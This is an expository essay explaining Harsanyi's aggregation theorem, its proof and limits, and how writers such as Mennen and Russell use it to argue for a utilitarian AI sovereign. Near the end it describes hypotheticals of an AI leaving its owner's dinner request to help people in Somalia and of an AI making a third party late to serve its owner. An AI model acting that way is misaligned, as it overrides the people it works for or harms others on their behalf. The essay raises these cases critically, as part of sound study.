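# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as a basis for a utilitarian AI sovereign

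## What do utility, Pareto and an AI sovereign mean?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how the preferences of many people can combine into one preference for the group. Roughly, if each person and the group as a whole choose consistently under risk, and the group follows its members' preferences whenever they all agree, then the group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi was writing about ethics and welfare economics, but decades later some people who work on AI safety began to apply the theorem to AI. They argue that an AI powerful enough to act for all of humanity should maximize such a sum.

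In this argument, "utility" is a term from decision theory, "Pareto" from welfare economics and "sovereign" from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Utility" is the most likely to mislead, because it sounds like usefulness or happiness but means neither here.

### Utility as a record of preference

In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents what someone prefers. Suppose a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, or of 0, 1 and 1,000.

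Numbers that only record the order of a person's preferences can't be used to compare gambles by their average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers an even chance of an outcome with utility 2 or one with utility 4, and another offers an even chance of 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only record an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing anything about the person, because the four outcomes stay in the same order. The second gamble's average is then 5, so it looks better than the first.

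We can solve this problem by building the numbers from gambles. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a known probability for each, such as $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize, and prizes may themselves be lotteries. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that a person's attitude to lotteries can be used to work out how far apart the outcomes are in that person's preferences.

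The traveler now has a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that ends in either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If the chance of Cardiff is tiny, the traveler takes Bangkok. If it is nearly 1, the traveler takes the lottery. At some chance in between, the traveler is indifferent. We can assign a utility of 0 to Amsterdam, the worst of the three, and 1 to Cardiff, the best. If the traveler is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, the same as the lottery's average (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). Another traveler might be indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is only 1/10. For that person, Bangkok has a utility of 1/10 and is barely better than Amsterdam.

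The average in that sum is the lottery's expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

### The four axioms

This procedure gives sensible answers only for a person whose preferences are consistent. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out four conditions that such preferences must meet, called the VNM axioms.

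Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.

The traveler's 3/4 depends on continuity, the assumption that whenever a person ranks three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This implies that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people object that they would never risk their lives for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

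The independence axiom requires that the part two lotteries have in common make no difference to the choice between them. For example, suppose two offers depend on the same coin toss. On tails, both leave the traveler at home. On heads, the first leads to Bangkok and the second to Amsterdam. Somebody who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam should prefer the first offer, and should still prefer it if tails meant a week in Cardiff under both offers. Philosophers and economists have disputed each of the four axioms as a requirement of reason.

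Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The travel example shows the idea of the proof. By continuity, Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, we may swap one for the other inside a bigger lottery, so an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to one between the best and worst outcomes, and the person prefers whichever gives the higher chance of the best. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, that chance is the expected utility. The person's choices look as if they had calculated expected utilities, but the theorem doesn't imply that they did.

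### What a change of scale leaves alone

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. We could have picked 1 and 5, and Bangkok, three quarters of the way up, would then get 4. The formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the old numbers to the new ones, and both sets represent the same traveler's preferences.

This holds in general. Take any utility function u, multiply it by a positive number a, and add any constant b. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, its new expected utility is

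EU′(L) = a × EU(L) + b.

If one lottery had a higher expected utility than another before the change, it still does afterward, so preferences stay the same. Mathematicians call such a change a positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit, which multiplies the number by 9/5 and adds 32 without changing the actual temperature.

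Any other kind of change can misrepresent the traveler's preferences. If we square the utilities, Bangkok drops from 0.75 to about 0.56 while Amsterdam and Cardiff stay at 0 and 1, so the numbers no longer reflect the indifference we started from.

So VNM utility measures the *relative* size of the gaps between outcomes. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on both scales. But the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call an outcome "twice as good" because its number is twice as large.

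This freedom is harmless for one person, but it becomes a problem when we add up two people's utilities. Suppose Ann, the traveler above, has to go on holiday with Ben, who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | **1.25** | 1 |
| Total, with Ann's utilities × 4 | 1 | 3.5 | **4** |
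| Total, with Ben's utilities × 4 | **4** | 2.75 | 1 |

Each city has the highest total in one row, even though Ann and Ben have the same preferences in all three. Adding a constant to either person's utilities wouldn't change the ranking, because it raises all three totals equally. The VNM axioms don't determine which row is correct. Even two people with identical preferences may differ in how much they care. In the encyclopedia's version of this point, one of them could be delighted with Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad option.

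### Unanimity, and rules for ranking

Some judgments about a group need no common scale because everyone in it agrees. The Pareto conditions, named after Vilfredo Pareto, cover those cases. Let x and y be two options, which in Harsanyi's setting may be lotteries or sure outcomes.

- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between x and y, society is indifferent too.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x.
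- Strong Pareto: if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, society prefers x. Writers usually assume Pareto indifference alongside it.

"Weak" describes the condition, not the preference. The condition is weak because it so rarely applies. If everyone but one person preferred x, and that person were indifferent, strong Pareto would rank x higher, but weak Pareto would leave the ranking open.

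Even the weak Pareto condition rules out some objectives that an engineer might choose. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of things like road space and grid capacity, gives an example in which two people bear costs of 1 and 2 under one decision and 3 and 3 under another. An engineer who minimized the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, would choose the second decision because its costs are equal, even though it leaves both people worse off.

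No Pareto condition can settle a conflict in which some people prefer x and others prefer y. To settle one, a group needs a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for the whole group from information about its members. Two such rules can both satisfy weak Pareto and still disagree. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 1, another gives each of them 5, and all the utilities are measured on the same scale. The utilitarian rule adds the utilities and ranks the first policy higher, 21 to 15. The maximin rule compares only the lowest utilities and ranks the second policy higher, 5 to 1.

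In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what such a rule could achieve if it used only each person's ranking, with no information about strength of preference. He proved that, with at least two people and at least three options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while also meeting three conditions. The rule must satisfy weak Pareto, give no single person the power to dictate the result, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two ("independence of irrelevant alternatives"). Arrow did not think the missing information existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* records his view that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning."

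VNM utilities hold more information than rankings, but this only partly explains how Harsanyi avoids Arrow's impossibility. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) sets out a result that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. If the rule uses full utility numbers but each person's scale can vary freely, as in the table above, Arrow's impossibility still holds. The rule also needs a common unit, so that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. Adding up utilities then satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. In Harsanyi's theorem, as Hall and colleagues note, this comparison between people enters through the weights, the fixed numbers that multiply each person's utility before the addition. Harsanyi also attempted less than Arrow, who wanted a rule that would work for any group. Harsanyi's theorem concerns one group of people with the preferences they actually have.

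### The sovereign

"Society" here could mean a planner, a legislature or one person's moral judgment, and in the AI safety argument it means a machine.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AIs by how they take part in the world. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be broad and long-range. A sovereign in this sense need not rule anybody. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would qualify. In the argument from Harsanyi, however, an AI sovereign is one that acts as a governing power.

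Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. He also did not assume that a sovereign is the most dangerous type, since a genie leaves enormous power with whoever gives the orders. Unlike the other types, a sovereign does not stop for new instructions, so its designers may not get a second chance to add anything they left out of its goal. If the sovereign is to act for everyone, that goal must already include some way of dealing with people who want different things.

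The best-known proposal for such a goal predates the term. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wish we were, and then act on it. Yudkowsky rejected majority voting as a way to settle disagreements, and wrote that a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled one among 60%, but gave no formula for weighing strength against numbers and described these questions as unsettled. Any such formula has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and a weighted sum of utilities is one candidate.

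## What does Harsanyi's theorem say, and why is it true?

There are many ways besides a weighted sum to combine people's utilities into one number. A planner could multiply the utilities together, look only at the lowest, or shrink the large ones before adding so that the badly off count for more. Harsanyi's theorem excludes all of these for a planner who satisfies the VNM axioms and respects unanimity. An example with two people shows why.

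### A planner who favors equality

Ann and Ben face three new outcomes. Outcome A gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, B gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and C gives each of them 0.4. The planner scores an outcome by adding the square roots of their utilities. This favors equal outcomes, because raising someone's utility from 0 to 0.4 adds 0.63 to the score, while raising it from 0.4 to 1 adds only 0.37. The planner ranks lotteries by their expected score, so its ranking satisfies all four VNM axioms.

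| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.26** |
| Coin flip between A and B | **0.5** | **0.5** | 1 |

The planner prefers C to the coin flip, 1.26 to 1, but Ann and Ben both prefer the coin flip, 0.5 to 0.4. So a planner who set out to be fair to Ann and Ben overrules both of them, and the example includes nobody else who could benefit.

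The planner could instead work out each person's expected utility first and take the square roots afterwards. The coin flip now scores 1.41 (twice the square root of 0.5), which beats C, so the planner agrees with both people. But A and B still score 1 each, so the planner prefers a coin flip between A and B to getting either one for certain. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because a lottery's expected utility is an average over its prizes and can't be higher than the best of them. The preference violates the independence axiom, so the planner no longer satisfies the VNM axioms. Critics of the independence axiom see nothing wrong with the preference, since the coin at least gives both people a chance.

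A planner who simply adds the utilities avoids both problems. A, B and the coin flip all score 1, and C scores 0.8. For this reason, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay that applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal, advises against adding a term for equality to an AI's goal.

### The statement

Take a group of n people and a set of lotteries. Suppose each person's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, so that person number i has a VNM utility function uᵢ. Suppose society's ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies the axioms, so that it has a VNM utility function W. And suppose Pareto indifference holds: whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. Then there are fixed numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that, for every lottery L,

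W(L) = w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L) + c,

where uᵢ(L) is person i's expected utility from L. The constant c never affects the ranking.

Pareto indifference is a stronger assumption than it looks. It applies only when everyone is indifferent between two options, but the options include lotteries as well as sure outcomes, and people who disagree about outcomes can still agree about lotteries. In the holiday example, Ann and Ben disagree about every pair of cities, yet both prefer Bangkok to a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam. Ann's expected utility is 0.75 for Bangkok and 0.6 for the lottery, and Ben's is 0.5 and 0.4. When there are enough outcomes, they are also both indifferent between some lotteries.

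The assumption does have some ethical content. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), a plain-language account of the argument, describes the Pareto condition as expressing a kind of individualism, on which only what is good or bad for individuals can affect what is good overall. Harsanyi meant to exclude the interests of a "superindividual state" and of impersonal cultural values. A planner who wanted to preserve an old language that no living person cared about at all would violate Pareto indifference.

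### Where the addition comes from

None of the assumptions involves a sum. In *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, Coulhon and Mongin (1989) gave a short proof that makes it fairly easy to see why one appears in the conclusion.

We first represent each lottery as a vector, a list of numbers giving each person's expected utility. The coin flip between A and B has the vector (0.5, 0.5), and C has the vector (0.4, 0.4).

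Different lotteries can share a vector. Suppose there is a fourth outcome, D, in which Ann and Ben both get 0. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of A, a 0.4 chance of B and a 0.2 chance of D gives each person an expected utility of 0.4, exactly as C does. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between this lottery and C, so by Pareto indifference society must be indifferent as well. The same holds for any two lotteries with the same vector. Nothing else about a lottery can affect W, including whether Ann and Ben win together or only at each other's expense. We can therefore write

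W(L) = F(u₁(L), …, uₙ(L))

for some function F. The original square-root planner already fails here, with a score of 1.26 for C and 0.8 for the other lottery.

So far F could be almost anything. It could be the product of the expected utilities, or the lowest of them. To narrow it down we need the assumption that society also maximizes expected utility. Take two lotteries L and M with vectors x and y, and let a biased coin decide between them, giving L with probability p and M otherwise. Each person's expected utility from this mixture is p times the figure for L plus (1 − p) times the figure for M, so the mixture's vector is px + (1 − p)y. Society's expected utility is also an average, pW(L) + (1 − p)W(M). Putting the two together gives

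F(px + (1 − p)y) = pF(x) + (1 − p)F(y).

In other words, F changes at a constant rate along a straight line from one vector to another. This excludes the other candidates. On the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the lowest utility rises from 0 to 0.5 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0, and the product does the same with a peak of 0.25.

The last step is to show that a function with this property must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Pick a reference vector z somewhere in the middle of the vectors that lotteries can produce, and let G(d) be the change in F when we move away from z by an amount d. Because F changes at a constant rate along any line, moving twice as far changes F by twice as much:

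G(2d) = 2G(d).

Now take two different moves, d and e. The point halfway between z + d and z + e is z + ½(d + e), and F at the halfway point is the average of F at the two ends. So G(½(d + e)) = ½G(d) + ½G(e), and doubling both sides gives

G(d + e) = G(d) + G(e).

Let d be a change in Ann's utility alone and e a change in Ben's alone. The effect of making both changes is the effect of the first plus the effect of the second, with no extra term for how the two combine. If w₁ is the change in F for each unit of Ann's utility, and w₂ the change for each unit of Ben's, then F is w₁ times Ann's utility plus w₂ times Ben's, plus a constant. With more people there are more terms, and the argument is the same. (If the available lotteries never let Ann's utility change without Ben's, the vectors all lie on a line. A formula of this kind still exists, but more than one set of weights will fit it.)

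Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same result using an example about distributing fruit, rather than vectors. Two people both like bananas best and coconuts least. The first receives an apple and the second a strawberry, with utilities a and s on their respective scales from coconut to banana. We want to find the moral value x of this outcome, on a scale where it is worth 0 if both people get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas.

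Let w be the moral value of giving the first person a banana and the second a coconut, and let v be the moral value of the reverse. The first person is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If the second person gets a coconut either way, the Pareto condition makes the apple and the lottery equally good overall, so giving the first person an apple and the second a coconut is worth a × w. By the same reasoning, giving the first person a coconut and the second a strawberry is worth s × v.

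Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives the first person the apple and the second a coconut, while tails gives the first a coconut and the second the strawberry. Each person has an even chance of the good fruit in both flips and so is indifferent between them. The flips must therefore be equally good overall, and

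½x + ½ × 0 = ½aw + ½sv.

So x is the weighted sum aw + sv. We add the two terms because the probabilities of separate ways to win add. The Pareto condition lets us replace a case where two people do well together with one where each does well separately, at the same odds.

This comparison of coin flips is also the best place to disagree with the theorem. Someone who thinks it matters whether people do well together or at one another's expense will deny that the two flips are equally good. They therefore reject the Pareto condition for lotteries, even if they accept it for outcomes that are certain.

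### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, observed that Harsanyi's own proof rested on implicit assumptions that the theorem does not need. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, identify one such assumption, that for every person there is some pair of lotteries about which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. This guarantees that we can vary Ann's utility while holding Ben's fixed.

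Coulhon and Mongin found a separate slip in the version that Harsanyi published in 1977. Harsanyi multiplied utility vectors by negative numbers and treated F as defined for the results, but F is defined only for vectors that some lottery produces. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, for example, no lottery produces (−0.4, −0.4). The step works for G, which measures changes from a point in the middle, so the proof above switches from F to G.

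In 1983 Michael Resnik published an apparent counterexample. It did not overturn the theorem, but it helped prompt a series of new proofs. Peter Fishburn's 1984 proof used a long induction. Border used a separating hyperplane, a flat surface that one can always place between a suitable set of points and a point outside it. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a very short proof modeled on one that Peter Hammond published in 1992. The note also lists an AI acting for many humans among the theorem's possible applications.

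Hänni's proof works for any finite number of outcomes. Each person's utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one per outcome, and so can society's. If society's list is not a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, part of it is left over, at right angles to every person's list and to the constant. Suppose a lottery's probabilities shift slightly in the direction of the leftover part. The probabilities still add up to 1, because the leftover part is at right angles to the constant, and nobody's expected utility changes, because it is at right angles to each person's list. But society's expected utility does change, so society prefers one lottery to the other even though every member is indifferent between them. Pareto indifference rules this out, so the leftover part must be zero.

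### Can a weight be negative?

Pareto indifference allows the weights to be positive, negative or zero. Hänni points out that a planner who maximized *minus* the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy it, because such a planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is.

The square-root planner turns out to be a case of this. With only A, B and C available, no two different lotteries have the same vector, so Pareto indifference never applies and the planner cannot violate it. By the theorem, the planner's scores must then be a weighted sum, and they are:

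W = −1.32 × Ann's utility − 1.32 × Ben's utility + 2.32.

This gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.26 for C, as it should. On these three outcomes, a planner who cares about equality has the same ranking as a planner who wants Ann and Ben to do badly. Adding outcome D separates the two, since the malicious planner would like D best and the square-root planner likes it least. But with D included, the square-root planner violates Pareto indifference, so no weights fit.

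We need a stronger Pareto condition to get sensible signs for the weights. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses the results that the economist John Weymark set out in 1991.

| Condition on society's ranking | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Positive, zero or negative |
| Semistrong Pareto: if nobody prefers y to x, society doesn't either | Positive or zero |
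| Strong Pareto, together with Pareto indifference | All positive |

To see why, suppose Ann prefers x to y and everyone else is indifferent. Under semistrong Pareto, society can't prefer y to x, so Ann's weight can't be negative. Under strong Pareto, society must prefer x, so her weight must be positive. Harsanyi stated the theorem with Pareto indifference in 1955 and suggested the strong version in a footnote.

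Weak Pareto implies semistrong Pareto if there is at least one pair of lotteries on which everybody has the same strict preference. Suppose nobody prefers y to x. If we mix a tiny chance of the unanimously preferred lottery into x, and the same chance of the unanimously rejected one into y, everyone strictly prefers the first mixture, so by weak Pareto society does too. This holds however small the chance is, which would be impossible if society preferred y to x. Therefore no weight is negative, and at least one is positive. But weak Pareto alone would still let a planner give most of the population a weight of zero.

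### When the weights are unique

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same utility function u, and society's is 2u. Then weights of 1 and 1 fit, but so do 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. Because Ann and Ben always want the same thing, we can't tell from the planner's choices which of them the planner is trying to please. The last row of the table then means that we can choose positive weights, even though others would also fit. Coulhon and Mongin doubted in 1989 that strong Pareto was enough to guarantee that positive weights exist when people's utilities overlap, but d'Aspremont and Mongin, citing later proofs, accept that it is.

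The weights are unique if each person has a preference about something that leaves everyone else indifferent. Harsanyi assumed this condition, known as independent prospects, without stating it. Coulhon and Mongin proved that it is equivalent to nobody's utility function being a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. With m possible outcomes, at most m − 1 people can meet this condition together. So if a planner for eight billion people sorted all possible futures into a few thousand types, the weights could never be unique. The condition is much easier to satisfy if the planner describes futures in enough detail to include the wallpaper in each person's kitchen.

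Even then, only the ratios between the weights are fixed, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking the same.

### If society only nearly respects unanimity

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that small departures from the Pareto condition weaken Harsanyi's conclusion only to a limited extent. This matters because no real planner, and no machine that engineers are likely to build, will follow unanimous preferences in every comparison. The theorem might be of little use if its conclusion failed as soon as one of its assumptions was slightly false.

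Let ε be a small positive number. Nascimento weakens semistrong Pareto so that, when nobody prefers y to x, society may still rank y above x, but by no more than ε on its own utility scale. In symbols,

if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person i, then W(x) ≥ W(y) − ε.

Nascimento proves that this holds if and only if some weighted sum with nonnegative weights is always within ε/2 of W. When ε is 0, this is Harsanyi's theorem. A similar result holds for Pareto indifference, with weights of any sign.

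With a finite number of outcomes, the distance to the nearest such weighted sum is exactly half the worst violation. We can check this on the square-root planner, with all four outcomes available. Its worst violation is to score C at 1.26 but the lottery that gives Ann and Ben the same 0.4 each at 0.8, a gap of about 0.46. The nearest weighted sum should therefore be about 0.23 away. That sum is Ann's utility plus Ben's plus 0.23, which is 0.23 too high for A, B and D and 0.23 too low for C. The planner's scores only run from 0 to 1.26, so a distance of 0.23 means it is not very close to being utilitarian.

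Another of Nascimento's examples shows when the result is most and least useful. There are three outcomes. One person wants the first, the other wants to avoid it, and neither cares which of the other two occurs. Suppose a planner assigns the outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. Neither person shares the planner's preference for the third outcome over the second, but the difference is only 0.1, so the planner's utilities are within 0.05 of a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. If the planner assigns 0, 0 and 1 instead, that difference spans the planner's whole scale. A constant would then fit the planner's utilities as well as any weighted sum, so the result is not useful.

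This helps anyone who wants to apply the theorem, but only with the Pareto condition. Nascimento still assumes that every person and the planner satisfy the VNM axioms exactly. Also, ε is measured on the planner's scale, so a gap that is small there could be large for people to whom the planner gives little weight.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that a social ranking already exists and shows what form it must have. If we can question the planner, we can recover the weights. For example, a planner who is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of B or D must be giving Ann half of Ben's weight. But the theorem doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know how to rank A against B, because every pair of positive weights satisfies all the assumptions. Since Harsanyi showed that social welfare must be a weighted sum but didn't identify the weights, *Putting Context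 into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds further axioms to fix them.

Equal weights don't follow either. Harsanyi claimed in 1977 that the theorem implies a version of Jeremy Bentham's rule, which counts everyone equally. Coulhon and Mongin reply that it can't. Treating people equally means giving the same answer if Ann and Ben swap utility functions, but the theorem is about one fixed set of utility functions, so it doesn't cover swaps. D'Aspremont and Mongin report a related objection from the economist Amartya Sen. If people's preferences changed, the theorem would still hold, but the weights might differ. A planner whose weights changed with people's preferences would not be following a utilitarian rule.

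Coulhon and Mongin therefore proved a version for rules that apply to every possible combination of VNM utility functions. They replace Pareto indifference with the requirement that two lotteries have the same social utility if each person's utility from the first under one combination equals their utility from the second under another. It follows that the weights are the same for every combination. If social utility also can't depend on who has which utility function, everyone's weight is equal. Mongin (1994) argued that a result of this kind answers at least one of Sen's main objections.

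But equal weights mean little until we have chosen a scale. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 4 and divide Ann's weight by 4, W stays the same, but weights that were equal no longer are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build the weights, whatever they are, into people's utility scales and then write the result as an unweighted sum. The rule that Coulhon and Mongin describe takes the scales as given, so its choices still depend on them, as the choice of city did in the holiday example. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having the same chance of being anyone, but it requires the observer to compare different people's utilities.

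The theorem also does not itself link utility to well-being, because the utilities in the sum represent only what people would choose under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism, and according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. For example, the same 0.75 for Bangkok would enter the weighted sum whether Ann would enjoy Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff or would enjoy it far less but hates to gamble.

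## How is the theorem used to argue for a utilitarian AI sovereign?

Nothing in Harsanyi's theorem is about machines, and nothing in it implies that anyone should build a planner. To get from the theorem to an AI that governs by adding up utilities, we need several more premises. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms. *(theorem)*
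2. The AI's ranking of the same lotteries satisfies them too. *(theorem)*
3. Whenever everyone's preferences agree, the AI's ranking agrees with them. *(theorem)*
4. The group of people is fixed, and they and the AI all assign the same probabilities to events. *(theorem, though writers often leave it unstated)*
5. So the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. *(follows from 1 to 4)*
6. An AI should serve people's preferences. *(added)*
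7. Everyone's utility should have the same weight, on some common scale. *(added)*
8. An AI should have the power to govern on everyone's behalf. *(added)*
9. So there should be an AI sovereign that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. *(conclusion)*

The argument is appealing mostly because of the premises it takes from the theorem. In a passage that Mongin quotes, Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" compared with those of the impartial-observer argument, though he admitted that we learn less from the theorem about the nature of morality. The three added premises are not trivial, and the theorem does not support them.

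*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and criticizes a widespread view in AI research that an AI with several principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible. But Harsanyi's proof would work just as well for things other than preferences. If we ranked lotteries by how good they were for each person's health, and the AI followed these rankings whenever they all agreed, the proof would give us a weighted sum of health.

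*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that equal weights must also be added to the theorem, though this is easy to do. Harsanyi thought the impartial-observer argument made the addition unnecessary.

The theorem does not specify who should govern. If its premises hold, they constrain a parliament as much as an AI. Hänni's list of possible applications includes the European Union deciding for its member states and a family deciding for its members, but Hänni warns that for quite a few items on the list, it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies.

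### Mennen's case against every other rule

In a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alex Mennen argued that a "Friendly AI", a powerful AI with goals that are good for humanity, would need to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. The obvious method is to put each person's utilities on a common scale and add them. Many people dislike this because of utility monsters, imaginary people who gain so much more from everything than others do that a utilitarian planner would give them all the resources. Mennen replied that the alternatives are worse, because an AI using any rule except a weighted sum can make a choice that is bad for everybody.

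The square-root planner, which overruled both Ann and Ben, is an example. Mennen's version of the theorem assumes weak Pareto and at least one pair of options on which everyone has the same strict preference. Mennen expected such a pair to exist almost always, since even terrorists care about something besides the opposite of what their victims want.

The theorem doesn't support Mennen's stronger claim that under any other rule "something will go horribly wrong." It shows that the AI will rank some pair of lotteries against everyone's wishes. But the AI may never have to choose between those two, and if its ranking is close to a weighted sum, the loss on the AI's own scale will be small. An early commenter on the post asked how likely the bad choice was and how much would be lost.

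Another early reply argued that when someone dislikes what a theorem implies about the real world, the right response is to ask which premise they reject, not to tell them that they can't argue with math. This seems correct. Mennen defended the VNM axioms as widely accepted requirements of rationality, and thought it slightly ridiculous for an AI to disagree with a unanimous population. But anyone who is more certain that utility monsters shouldn't get everything than that the AI must satisfy the independence axiom can reject the axiom rather than accept the conclusion. The reply also pointed out that Mennen had assumed a fixed group of people with fixed preferences, and a note in the post now makes this explicit.

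A third reply tested the argument by also requiring that the AI leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Suppose one person wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that tossed a coin between paperclips and staples would raise both chances to 50%. But an AI that maximizes a weighted sum will make whatever the person with the larger weight wants, and the other person's chance falls to zero. If the weights are equal, the AI is indifferent between the coin toss and either product, so its goal gives it no reason to toss the coin.

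So both people could have good reason to resist an AI that satisfies all of Mennen's axioms, at least until they know the weights. But the extra demand isn't obviously right either. As someone pointed out at the time, it would protect a kidnapper, who would be worse off if the AI freed the victim.

### Russell's robots

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the theorem in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behavior. Preferences need to be combined across people only when a machine affects more than one person, and Russell takes the rule for combining them from Harsanyi's theorem.

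Russell's book presents the weighted sum as the theorem's result and equal weights as something for which Harsanyi "further argues." It also identifies a crucial assumption that Harsanyi left unstated, which is that people share the same probabilities. If people start with different beliefs, the weights have to shift over time toward the people whose predictions come true.

Russell also sees a practical difficulty with equal weights, which he calls the Somalia problem. Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot to make dinner. The robot replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia wouldn't benefit either. Russell suggests that the robot may need some loyalty to its owner, or that society may have to pay Harriet for its share of the robot's time. Equal weights suit a public agent much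 better than a machine that somebody owns.

One alternative is to give everyone an AI that serves only its owner. Rohin Shah, who summarized Russell's book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, explains the worry that this would most benefit the people who care least about others, because their AIs could use plans that a more considerate person's AI would rule out. For example, if Harriet were going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her AI might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Laws against such behavior might fail, since a superintelligent AI could find loopholes. Shah was less worried about loopholes than Russell. He thought that if everyone had such an AI, people might go on punishing each other for antisocial behavior much as they do now.

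Russell later defended adding utilities against a different objection, that humanity has no single set of values to put into a machine. An earlier essay had made this argument, and Gardels printed Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, published in the magazine *Noema*. Russell agreed that there is no single set of values, but answered that an AI which maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect this plurality. If an action affected only Chinese people, the AI would follow their supposedly communitarian values, and if it affected only Americans, it would follow their supposed individualism. If it affected both, there would have to be tradeoffs, whether an AI, the United Nations or God made the decision.

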